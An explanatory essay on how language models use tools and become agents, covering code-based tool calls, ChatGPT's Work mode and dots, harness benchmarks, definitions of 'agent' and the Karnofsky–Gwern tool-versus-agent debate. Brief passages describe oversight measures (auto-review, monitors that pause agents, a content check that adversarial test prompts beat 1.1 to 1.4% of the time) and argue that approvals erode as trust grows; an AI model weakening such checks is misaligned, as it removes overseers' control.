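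A program can also call other tools. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models do better when they write tool calls as Python, a method the paper calls CodeAct, instead of JSON or text in a fixed format. The tests covered 17 models, most of them from 2023.

On tasks that needed only one call, the strongest model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, got 76.7% of calls right in Python and 82.7% in JSON. Wang and colleagues suspected this was because the companies had trained their models specifically to write JSON. Code did better on 82 harder tasks, which usually required several tools and allowed up to ten turns. The same model solved 61 of them with code, 44 with text and 43 with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns on average with code.

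The likely reason is that Python has loops and variables. To look up the price of an item in twelve shops, a model that writes JSON has to make twelve calls and then copy the prices from its context into its next output. A model that writes Python can look up the prices in one loop, store them in a list and print the lowest. That also explains why the advantage disappeared when a task needed only one call.

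Code did best for 12 of the 17 models, but that count overstates code's advantage. It includes CodeLlama 34B, an open model from Meta that solved two tasks with code and none with the other formats. Claude Instant, a small commercial model, solved 26 tasks with JSON and only 17 with code. No open model solved more than 13 of the 82 tasks in any format, so the main finding depends on a few commercial models that are now long out of date. Wang and colleagues also trained two small open models on about 7,000 examples of this kind of work, chosen partly to show recovery from errors. In the example they published, one of these models used Python's error messages to fix its own program.

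Anthropic later built the idea into its developer interface as "programmatic tool calling". The label of the test version in LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling*, documentation for a program that connects developers to many AI companies, dates it to November 2025. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of a check on whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary calls, thousands of lines of expenses pass through the context window. With the newer method, the work goes as follows:

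1. Claude writes one Python program that loops over the employees and calls the expenses tool for each.
2. The program starts in the sandbox. When it reaches a tool call, it pauses, and the developer's harness runs the tool.
3. The result goes to the waiting program and does not enter the context window.
4. After the last employee, the program prints the names of those who overspent, and Claude reads only that.

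In the earlier example, the prompt took 2,000 tokens and each call with its result took 1,500. At those sizes, the model would process 357,000 tokens in total if it made 20 calls one after another, but about 5,500 if a single program made the calls and returned a short list. Making all 20 calls in parallel would take 34,000 tokens, so much of the saving doesn't require code.

Anthropic's own measurements are mixed, which fits this arithmetic. On a project management benchmark with 75 tools, programmatic calling cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. On two benchmarks of difficult web research, it raised performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens, because code could filter the search results before the model read them. On a customer service benchmark where each turn needed only one or two calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and the cost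 rose by about 8%. Programmatic calling doesn't help when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call.

Less obviously, the method can miss problems in the data. A model that reads 20 expense reports might notice that one is in yen, but a program that compares the numbers with a limit will miss this unless the model wrote it to check currencies. The strict mode that guarantees well-formed arguments is also unavailable for these calls. Anthropic argued in its announcement that agents should be able to choose between code and step-by-step reasoning depending on the task.

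### Image generation

DALL·E 3, ChatGPT's image generator from 2023, received information about the conversation only through a description written by the chat model. If a user liked a picture of a house but asked for a red door, the new picture would often show a different house.

A native image model handles text and pictures in one network and produces the picture itself, so it can use the whole conversation, including earlier pictures. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-4o in 2025, as did Google with the Gemini image models nicknamed Nano Banana.

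The current ChatGPT image generator combines the approaches. It accepts images as well as text, but it is used through a tool call. In OpenAI's developer API, a main model such as GPT-6 Astra determines when to generate an image, rewrites the user's request and passes it to a separate GPT Image model. OpenAI's example asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't specify which animal has the scarf. Without asking the user, the main model puts the scarf on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and that the style is heartwarming. Developers can read the rewritten prompt, which helps them work out whether a disappointing picture came from the prompt or from the image model.

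When the user asks for a change, the main model can send the existing picture and the new instruction to the generator, which edits the picture. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), OpenAI promises more reliable editing over several turns and says that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its models.

Whether the model checks the picture depends first on what the tool returns. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, returns the picture's web address to the model, so the model can't spot a mistake such as a sixth finger unless something loads the picture. OpenAI's interface can keep the picture itself in the context, as OpenAI's *Image generation* explains. xAI lets Grok generate a picture and then edit it within one request, which allows something like the repair cycle for code. A model that can do this may not do it often, and the second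 picture may not always be better.

ChatGPT also gained a "thinking" mode for images in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), it can search the web, reason about the request and make several images from one prompt. Learn Prompting, a site that teaches people to use AI models, described this as part of a trend that began with Google's Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's account focuses on the research and planning behind an image and doesn't report how often the system finds a fault in a finished image and redraws it.

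Before the user sees the finished picture, another model automatically checks it for violations of OpenAI's content policy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, when OpenAI tested prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images, 1.1 to 1.4% of them succeeded despite all the safeguards. The check doesn't assess quality, so a picture of a horse with five legs would pass. Much of the correction therefore happens between turns, when the user looks at the picture and asks for a change.

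### Feedback from the three tools

| Tool | What the model sends | What runs | What comes back | Which errors are visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A query, or a page to open | A search engine or page loader | Addresses, excerpts and page text | Missing pages, but not false statements |
| Code | A program or command | Python or a command line in a sandbox | Output, error messages, a return code and files | Crashes, but not wrong assumptions |
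| Images | A description, sometimes with a picture | An image model | A picture or its address | Blocked requests; anything else takes a look at the picture |

Code execution gives the clearest signal of a mistake because Python stops when a program breaks the language's rules. The error message usually identifies the line and the problem, so the model can act on it without knowing the program's subject. Search engines don't mark which pages are true. A false page looks like a true one, and the model may have searched because it didn't know enough to tell them apart.

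An image generator almost always returns an image, but no fixed rule can determine whether that image is right. A model that can read images can compare the picture with the request, but it may miss errors such as an extra finger. Code can check things that have a definite test, such as whether a picture has the right dimensions or whether a column of figures from a web page adds up to the total in the text.

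These differences affect how much a model can correct before a person steps in. When code crashes, the error message prompts the model to try again, and it may make ten attempts before the user sees a reply. A plausible but false web page or a slightly wrong image doesn't prompt another attempt, so the model may stop there and give a confident answer.

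## What long-running agents add to the loop

A chat turn ends with a reply, and nothing happens until the user writes again. An agent that works for hours, or returns to the same job every Monday, runs the same tool loop inside a larger harness. The harness keeps files between sessions, fits a long job into a limited context window, holds logins to the user's accounts and can start the loop without a message from the user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 in two ChatGPT modes, Chat and Work, which can be compared fairly directly because they differed mostly in these additions.

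### Chat and Work in August 2026

Willison found OpenAI's advice on when to use each mode almost useless because he had long used Chat for the tasks it assigned to Work. He experimented to find out what Chat lacked. The table shows how the modes compared on 30 August 2026. It covers the version of Work that runs on OpenAI's computers, not the desktop version, which can work directly on the user's files.

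| | Chat | Work | What the addition allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A new, empty file system for each conversation | Files stay available to later sessions | Continuing earlier work |
| Network access for code | Blocked | Apparently open by default; the user can restrict it to listed sites | Installing software and using online services |
| Websites | Search and page loading | Also a full Chrome browser | Clicking buttons and filling in forms |
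| Subagents | No | Yes | Dividing a job among several loops |
| Publishing | No | Websites, with databases if needed | Results that stay online |
| Scheduled prompts | Yes | Yes, with Work's tools | Starting without a new message |

Willison listed scheduled prompts as a Work feature but noted that Chat now had them too, according to The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), a summary of the same post.

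In one test that used several of these additions at once, Willison asked Work in a single sentence to find every place in London with a "pelican in her piety", a medieval Christian image of a pelican feeding her young with her own blood, and to build a website about them. Work produced a site with 28 locations and a downloadable data file. In Chat, a user could have got the list and perhaps the code for the site, but would have had to put the site online themselves.

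Parts of the comparison are out of date. In September OpenAI added a stronger model to Work, announced in *GPT‑6 Astra*, and launched dots, a more independent kind of agent. It has also begun merging the two modes. Long-running agents still make the same additions to the chat loop, and each removes a particular limit.

### Written plans and compaction

OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that Work handles long projects by breaking them into smaller steps. A common method is to have the model list the steps and mark each one when it is done. The harness keeps the list where the model will read it again, so the model doesn't lose track of the goal after hundreds of tool results. The list helps only if it records what is finished and the model acts on that record. BabyAGI also made lists in 2023, but kept going back to the first item.

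Compaction, in which the harness replaces old context with a summary, keeps the context window from limiting the number of steps. In the earlier example, where the prompt took 2,000 tokens and each call took 1,500, a 200,000-token window had room for 132 calls. If the model writes a 2,000-token summary after every 20 calls and the harness deletes everything the summary covers, the context never exceeds 34,000 tokens, however long the run is. Over 100 calls, the model reads about 1.95 million input tokens instead of 7.78 million. With caching, the saving is smaller, and the input costs about $1.96 instead of $3.05.

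The model can no longer see anything the summary omits. If the summary leaves out the user's early explanation of how the shop records refunds, later totals may be wrong with no error message. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessBridge*, also warn of summaries that describe things that never happened. To address this, they keep the complete history outside the context window and require each statement in a summary to refer to a specific part of it.

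### Files and memory

Anything an agent "remembers" from last week is text or files that the harness kept. In Work, the harness saves the agent's folders to permanent storage and restores them on whichever virtual machine runs the next session. Willison had 171 folders by late August and found that a change made in one session appeared immediately in the others.

Shlok found that this matters less than it might seem. The agent could open another task's folder when told to, but did not look there on its own, and the folder names were strings of random characters. It got its knowledge of earlier tasks from other parts of ChatGPT:

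- a short summary of recent tasks and files, which the harness adds to each new task
- a search tool called Personal Context, which returns excerpts from old conversations
- a profile of the user, which ChatGPT updates in the background and the agent can read but not edit

OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, gives the model more control by letting it write memory files that later tasks load by default. The agent can record a useful lesson itself rather than rely on the product to save it, but a false note also carries over into later tasks. Shlok suspects that OpenAI separated memory from the workspace partly for safety. An earlier product, the ChatGPT agent of July 2025, had its own virtual computer but no memory at launch. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists the lack of memory among the agent's safety measures.

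An agent can also reuse a method by means of a skill, which Zhang and colleagues define as a reusable procedure that covers the order of the tools, the checks along the way and what to do when a step fails. When Willison asked Work to list its skills and tools, it listed 44 skills and 223 tools, six of which Willison had added. OpenAI recommends only 20 or so tools at the start of a turn, so the harness probably doesn't give the model all 223 definitions at once.

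### Subagents

A subagent is a second tool loop that the main model starts with a tool call whose argument describes the job. The harness gives the subagent its own context window, runs it until it finishes, and returns only its report to the main model.

This saves context and time. Suppose a report draws on five sources that take 20 calls each. Five subagents would read 357,000 input tokens each, or about 1.79 million in total, compared with 7.78 million for a single agent. The main model would also need a small number of tokens to read their reports. The subagents can work at the same time. Willison could run them on any of three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Luna and Terra. He understood that the highest reasoning setting, Ultra, delegates more readily.

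The drawback is that neither side has all the information. A subagent receives only its description, unless the harness gives it more. The main model receives only the report, so it can miss oddities in the data, just as it can when a program returns only a short result.

### The browser and saved logins

ChatGPT's 2023 browser could not submit forms, so it was no use for most tasks that require an account. Work's browser can click, type and move files, and it stays logged in. Shlok signed in to Google during one task and found that a new task was signed in too.

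The browser runs on a different computer from the agent, which controls it through tool calls. When a site asks for a password, the user can take over the browser, type it in and hand control back. The password and the browser's saved profile never reach the agent. The agent does receive a record of the sites where it may act and whether it may transfer files to or from them.

Some websites still don't work in the agent's cloud browser. Amazon's US site rejected it as an unsupported client, and Google Photos repeatedly timed out when Shlok asked Work to copy an album. Both tasks succeeded when the agent ran on Shlok's own computer, so the failures came from where the browser ran, not from the model.

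### Starting without a message

ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in January 2025. *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (Willison, 2025) shows that these tasks work through an ordinary tool. If a user writes "Remind me to write the tests in five minutes", the model calls the scheduling tool with a prompt and a time, and its turn ends. A scheduler, which is conventional software, tracks the time and sends the prompt to the model five minutes later.

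Work uses the same scheduler but gives each run the agent's tools. A standalone task starts each run afresh from a saved prompt. A "heartbeat" resumes an existing conversation with its context intact, which suits jobs like checking on a slow process every few minutes. When Shlok tested Work in the summer, heartbeats ran only in the desktop app. An event can also start a run. OpenAI's example is an email with feedback that prompts the agent to update a presentation.

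Bounded tool use starts with a user's message, so a loop started by a schedule or trigger no longer fits that description, but the user still chose the job. Work went slightly further by suggesting tasks. It found a call in Shlok's calendar and offered to prepare a briefing, but did nothing until Shlok sent the suggested prompt. The briefing turned out to be useful.

### A weekly report in Chat and in Work

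Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example wants a report every Monday on last week's sales, emailed complaints, and the stock at a supplier whose website requires a login.

| Stage | In Chat | In Work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Nothing | **User** connects the sales system and email, signs in to the supplier's site, describes the report and picks a time |
| Starting each week | **User** writes a message | The scheduler sends the saved prompt |
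| Collecting data | **User** uploads the sales file and complaints and copies the stock figures | The agent reads all three sources; **user** signs in again if the login has expired |
| Analysis | The model writes and runs a program | The agent runs a saved program or writes a new one |
| Checking | **User** reads the report | **User** reads the report |
| Sending | **User** downloads the report and emails it | **User** approves the email, unless the agent has permission to send it |

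Chat can also use connected apps, which would save the owner some uploading, but it would not reach the supplier's stock page, which needs a browser with a login. Work takes longer to set up and is worth using only if the report recurs or the data take a long time to collect.

Persistence also causes problems. A standalone task opens a new folder each week, so the saved prompt must include the location of last week's program. A heartbeat returns to the old folder, but Shlok found that a task keeps its own copy of an uploaded file and does not update it when the version in ChatGPT's file library changes. If the owner revises the sales targets there, the report may keep using the old ones. And if the program counts refunds as sales, as in the earlier example, a saved copy of it will repeat the mistake every Monday. In Chat, the owner handles the data each week and has more chances to notice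 such errors.

It is hard to tell from OpenAI's evidence how much time this saves in practice. The company reports that Work cut its finance team's month-end closing and forecasting from days to hours, and quotes a marketing executive at Zapier, a software company, whose weekly dashboard showed "seven figures in potential sales". OpenAI chose both success stories for a launch and gave no count of the reports that people had to correct.

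### Dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026. *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer. The user gives it goals and decides what it may do without asking (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). People can message or call a dot in ChatGPT and reach it from Slack and Microsoft Teams, and it sends them questions and progress updates.

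The main difference from Work in August is that a dot looks for things to do when it has no task. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this "proactive research", and that while doing it the dot can read the user's connected apps but not send messages or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it.

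Before a dot takes an action that could affect an account or share information, a separate check called auto-review must clear it. Work has a similar check, in which another OpenAI model examines important actions. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

OpenAI extended dots to its cheaper Plus subscription on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a recently bought television, checks the shop's policy and requests a refund once the user approves. The same update let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). That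 approval may cover many later actions on the site, although auto-review still applies to some. A new screen shows what a dot is doing in the background and lets the user stop or redirect it.

There is little independent evidence of how well dots work. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports having rarely found an agent helpful but being amazed by what a dot flagged without being asked. This is one reporter's impression from a short trial, and flagging things is easier to get right than acting on them. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in the United States three weeks earlier, and Riley notes that, like OpenAI's dots, it runs on a dedicated cloud computer.

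### The same model in different harnesses

Wang and colleagues changed only the harness, to separate its contribution from the model's. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming tasks for an agent at a command line, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects.

The HarnessBridge harness adds a small model with 0.8 billion parameters between the main model and the computer. Before each step, the small model passes on, shortens or drops each part of the history, and puts a list of open goals, unresolved errors and established facts at the top. After the main model proposes an action, the small model either lets it through or rejects it with a reason and a suggestion. A rejection must cite evidence from the history; otherwise the action goes ahead.

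The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench for two open models, with the average input per task in millions of tokens.

| Harness | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: solved | Input tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus 2 | 30.3% | 2.31 | 19.1% | 1.87 |
| Terminus-KIRA | 27.0% | 9.59 | 6.7% | 4.90 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 29.2% | 6.32 | 11.2% | 1.60 |
| OpenHands | 27.0% | 2.61 | 13.5% | 1.28 |
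| Qwen-Coder | 24.7% | 4.19 | 10.1% | 1.41 |
| Meta-Harness | 31.5% | 2.20 | 14.6% | 1.33 |
| HarnessBridge | 33.7% | 1.23 | 20.2% | 0.42 |

GLM solved 18 tasks with the best harness and 6 with the worst. No harness was best in every test. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen scored highest with Terminus 2, at 61.6% compared with 60.2% for HarnessBridge, and GLM scored highest with Meta-Harness, at 49.6% compared with 46.0% for HarnessBridge.

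Stronger models gained little accuracy on Terminal-Bench when Wang and colleagues replaced Terminus 2 with HarnessBridge. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 64.0% to 65.2%, a gain of one task. GPT-5.4 stayed at 53.9%, but its average input fell from 9.41 million tokens to 0.99 million. That reduction is somewhat overstated because the count leaves out the small model's input.

Changing the model made a larger difference. With Terminus 2 as the harness for every model, success rates ranged from 18.0% for GPT-5.4 nano to 64.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. HarnessBridge raised GPT-5.4 nano's rate only to 22.5%. This suggests that a modern harness alone would not have made AutoGPT reliable, though the comparison depends on which models and harnesses it includes, and none of these models dates from 2023. The comparison also doesn't measure the value of saved logins, schedules or memory from earlier weeks, because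 each Terminal-Bench task starts on a fresh computer with a written instruction.

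## Definitions: where tool use ends and an agent begins

ChatGPT's Work mode and dots are agents by almost any definition, but it is less clear whether Chat is one. By the broadest definitions, ChatGPT became an agent as soon as it could search the web, which makes tool use in chat an early form of agent and not just a precursor. Stricter definitions require the model to choose its own steps, coordinate many of them, or work without supervision.

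Researchers argued about the word "agent" long before language models. Willison quotes a 1994 paper in which Michael Wooldridge repeated Carl Hewitt's remark that "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing for their field as "what is intelligence?" was for mainstream AI. Willison (2024), in *Building effective agents*, a short note on an Anthropic post of the same name, complained that most people who used the word assumed everyone else shared their definition. Willison had also asked for definitions on Twitter and received 211, which Google's Gemini sorted into 13 groups.

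### Tools in a loop

By September 2025, Willison had settled on the definition quoted earlier, in which an agent is a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A technical term is useful only if people agree on its meaning, and most developers of these systems seemed to use this one. The definition includes a goal because the loop needs a stopping point. Willison considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it because a main model can set goals for its subagents. The definition doesn't require memory either, because the conversation already contains the earlier steps and a developer can add long-term memory as another tool. The saved files and logins that separate Work from Chat therefore don't affect whether either counts as an agent under this definition.

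Willison most dislikes it when businesses use "agent" to mean a replacement for an employee, because software cannot take responsibility for what it does. He also blames much of the confusion on OpenAI, which uses the word in different ways. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". ChatGPT agent was a product that operated a web browser. The company's Agents SDK, a software kit for developers, is closer to the idea of an agent as tools in a loop.

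Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic needed a definition that worked for single tool calls because it cannot reliably group the calls from its customers' programs into sessions. It considers this definition compatible with Willison's, but the definition is slightly broader because it doesn't require a loop, so a program that has the model send one message and then stops would also count.

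Both definitions are easy to apply, but they put a chatbot that looks up opening hours in the same category as a dot with its own computer.

### Who chooses the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes workflows from agents by what controls the sequence of steps. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the sequence. For example, the code might have a model write an outline, check that the outline meets certain criteria, and then have the model write the document. In an agent, the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use.

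The distinction matters to developers, who have to test the system and pay for it. Workflows are predictable and consistent, while agents suit open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be predicted. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. Anthropic advised developers to start with the simplest solution, often a single model call. In Anthropic's view, tools alone do not make a model an agent, because workflows and agents are both built from models with search, tools and memory.

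Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) keeps this definition and illustrates it with an expense claim. Claude reads the receipts from a business trip and submits them one by one, but the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude does not know the limit, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. A workflow could do the same only if the developer had anticipated the problem.

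The line between tool use and agents is not sharp. Schluntz and Zhang classify one design as a workflow even though its central model decides how to divide the task and what to delegate to other models. *Trustworthy agents in practice* contrasts agents with chatbots, but the chatbots it describes simply answer questions. A chat model that searches, reads the results and chooses its next search directs its own process, as an agent does.

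### One call or many dependent ones

Xu and colleagues focus more on how hard the task is than on who is in control. They complain that researchers use terms such as "tool calling" and "orchestration" loosely, although the terms refer to different levels of capability. In a longer task, a model has to not only pick the right tool and write a valid call, but also work out which calls depend on others, which can run at the same time, how to recover from a failure and when to change the plan.

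These decisions affect one another, so a model can get every call right and still fail at the task. Suppose a shop has five lamps left and an agent is handling two orders for four lamps each. If it checks the stock for both orders in parallel, each check correctly reports five lamps, and the agent may then accept both orders, promising eight lamps. Testing each call separately would not catch this mistake.

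Xu and colleagues describe a kind of problem more than a kind of system, and give no number of calls at which orchestration begins. Counting calls would not work well, because a model can put 20 calls into one Python program, as in the earlier employee budget example. Dependence between steps is a better criterion, but it is harder to measure.

### Degrees of autonomy

Other researchers use a scale instead of a single dividing line. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

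Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user. They apply their five levels of autonomy to one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work; the agent suggests searches and summarizes pages on request |
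| 2 | Collaborator | They edit a plan together and divide the work; the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for preferences and feedback along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read a log or switch it off |

The example supports their main argument, that developers choose how autonomous an agent is and that a more capable model doesn't automatically make it more so. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

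The proposed method for measuring autonomy weakens this argument. A tester first runs the agent alone, then gradually adds help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone gets level 5, so a better model could move an agent up the scale with no change to its design. Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of each deployment, shaped by the model, the product and the user's habits. This seems more accurate, since a user who approves every request without reading it is acting as an observer rather than an approver.

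Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that one scale is too few. They compared seven definitions from computer science and derived four dimensions:

- autonomy, from none to full
- efficacy, or how much the system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is
- goal complexity, from one simple goal to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order
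- generality, or how wide a range of tasks it can handle

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want regulators to match oversight to each system's profile, because the same model can have very different profiles with different tools. Efficacy is the hardest part of a profile to apply to software. They distinguish simulated environments, physical ones and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a customer's account does not clearly belong in any of the three.

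### Four cases compared

The definitions disagree most clearly on specific cases:

- **One search.** A user asks a chatbot when the swimming pool opens. The model searches once and answers.
- **A forty-step report.** A user asks a chatbot for a research report. The model makes forty searches, page visits and calculations without asking any questions, and the user can only wait or press stop.
- **An unattended mailbox.** Whenever an email arrives, the developer's code has a model look up the customer's order, write a reply and send it, always in that order. Nobody reads the replies first.
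- **A week-long coding job.** A model plans, writes and tests a large program, and asks the user about design choices along the way.

| Definition | One search | Forty-step report | Unattended mailbox | Week-long coding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in a loop | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, because the code fixes the sequence | Yes |
| Tools for taking actions | Yes, if a search is an action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
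| Model chooses the next step | Barely | Yes | No, it is a workflow | Yes |
| Many dependent calls | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| User's role | Operator (level 1) | Observer (level 5) | Observer (level 5) | Consultant (level 3) |
| Autonomy | Restricted | High | High | Intermediate |
| Goal complexity | Minimal | Intermediate | Low | High |
| Effect on the world | None directly | None directly | Lasting | Lasting |

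The grades for autonomy, goal complexity and effect are approximate, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their levels only in general terms.

The coding job counts as an agent under every yes-or-no definition. Anthropic reports one such job, in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The definitions differ most on the mailbox assistant. Schluntz and Zhang would call it a workflow because it makes only a few calls in a fixed sequence, but it has the highest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. If the developer let the model decide whether to look up the customer's order or ask the customer a question, the workflow would become an agent. Customers might not notice the change, but the developer would have many more sequences to test. Who chooses the next step is a poor guide to how much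 harm the system can do, because a wrong reply reaches the customer in either version.

The forty-step report also has a higher level of autonomy than the coding job, although it is far shorter and takes place entirely within a chat. It matches Feng and colleagues' example of level 5 almost exactly. It is less risky than the mailbox example because it changes nothing outside the conversation, and only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework has a separate scale for that difference.

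The definition also determines when ChatGPT became an agent. By Willison's definition, it was already one in March 2023, with its first plugins. If an agent has to coordinate many dependent calls, a better date is April 2025, when o3 began to call tools as it reasoned.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In an older debate, "tool AI" meant a whole system that only gives advice, not a program that a model can call. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute, a nonprofit trying to make future AI safe, assumed without good reason that a very advanced AI would have to be an agent.

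Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then summarizes the result for a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected tools to be much safer, because people could inspect the reasoning and a system with no goals of its own would have no motive to deceive them. Almost all software already worked as a tool, so he thought people should picture advanced AI that way by default.

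Tool use in chat does not fit neatly on either side of this line. The harness carries out each search the model requests, but the final answer is still advice. Karnofsky considered something similar in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, when replying to the objection that a tool would have to act to collect data. He suggested that the tool might have a fixed set of safe, simple actions, such as using Google's API. People could later give it more autonomy in one area at a time by removing a particular human check once experience showed that the system worked as intended.

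Karnofsky therefore predicted that tools could develop into agents, but that people could choose how far to take that development. Some critics had argued that developers would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. Karnofsky replied that such developers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures should be used to stop them. A system administrator who commented on the post described a more ordinary route, which was to let a script act with as little human input as possible once it answered a question reliably. The commenter called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent "natural", but had learned to do it safely only after "many errors".

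The essayist Gwern (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this progression would be hard to resist, first for economic reasons. People want a job done, not just advice on how to do it, and having to approve every action slows the system down. Suppose each step of a forty-step job takes the model 10 seconds and the user 20 seconds to approve. The job takes 20 minutes. Even an infinitely fast model would only reduce that to 13 minutes and 20 seconds, while removing the approvals would reduce it to 6 minutes and 40 seconds. As the model gets faster, approvals take up a larger share of the time. People also check less carefully as they come to trust a system, so their approval becomes less useful.

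Gwern's other argument was that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to think and when to consult a database can learn more from the same effort. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by taking no action, so in principle it should never do worse than one, provided it learns when not to act.

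Gwern concluded that a world of tool AIs would be highly unstable, because people who used agents would outcompete people who did not. Regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents, but the competitive pressure would remain. Gwern also cites an opposing view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tool AIs would win economically despite the advantages of agents.

Language models only partly support the argument about intelligence. They gained much of their general ability by predicting existing text, without taking actions, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture. Reinforcement learning came later and made them better at long tasks, as Gwern would have expected. Gwern also noted that GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, could imitate agents well, so training a model purely as a tool may not prevent agent-like behaviour.

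Karnofsky described fairly well how tools would develop into agents, and Gwern described why. OpenAI's first browser was read-only and had a fixed set of simple actions, of the kind Karnofsky had in mind. OpenAI later relaxed the browser's limits in stages, but it was selling a product to people who wanted finished work, and so were its competitors. Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the default has held up less well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all now offer agents. But neither writer gave a date or a measure of success, and better models would have made agents more attractive even without competition.

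## Theory: what tools add and what length costs

Gwern argued that agents would outperform tools, but did not calculate by how much. More recent theory is narrower and more exact. Proofs from 2025 show that a model with a tool can do things the same model cannot do alone, and a short formula shows how quickly small errors ruin a long run. Both rely on simplifying assumptions, so the results apply only where those assumptions hold.

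### What a code runner adds

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) compares two systems built on the same language model, one that can only write text and one that can also call a deterministic tool, such as a Python interpreter, which always returns the same output for the same input. A model's support for a given prompt is the set of complete texts, or trajectories, that it has any chance of producing. A trajectory with a one-in-a-trillion chance is useless in practice, so Lin and Xu work mainly with "empirical support", which includes only trajectories whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

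They start from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training can make some of a model's trajectories more likely, but it cannot add one that had no chance before. Researchers call this limit the "invisible leash". Lin and Xu's proof that a tool gets around it has four steps:

1. The model with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, simply by never calling the tool.
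2. Suppose a problem requires the output of a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives each input its own random string of *m* bits and always returns the same string for the same input.
3. The model with the tool can call the oracle and copy the string. The text-only model has to guess, and it guesses correctly with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
4. If the model with the tool produces a correct solution with probability *P*, the text-only model produces it with probability *P* × 2⁻ᵐ. When *m* is large enough, this is below ε while *P* is still above it.

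With 20 bits, the text-only model is already about a million times less likely to succeed. But the result is almost true by construction, since nobody can work out a random string by reasoning. It shows that a tool helps when it has information the model lacks, and a Python interpreter mostly has no such information. Real functions that resemble random oracles, such as the hash function SHA-256, are ordinary algorithms that a model could in principle work through in text.

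Lin and Xu's other theorem deals with this by limiting the number of tokens. A Python loop that checks every number from 1 to *N* takes a few dozen tokens, whether *N* is ten or ten million. A model that does the checks in text has to write something for each number, so at ten tokens per number it would fill a 200,000-token context window after 20,000 numbers. For any token budget, there is a problem size at which the program still fits but the checks written out in text do not.

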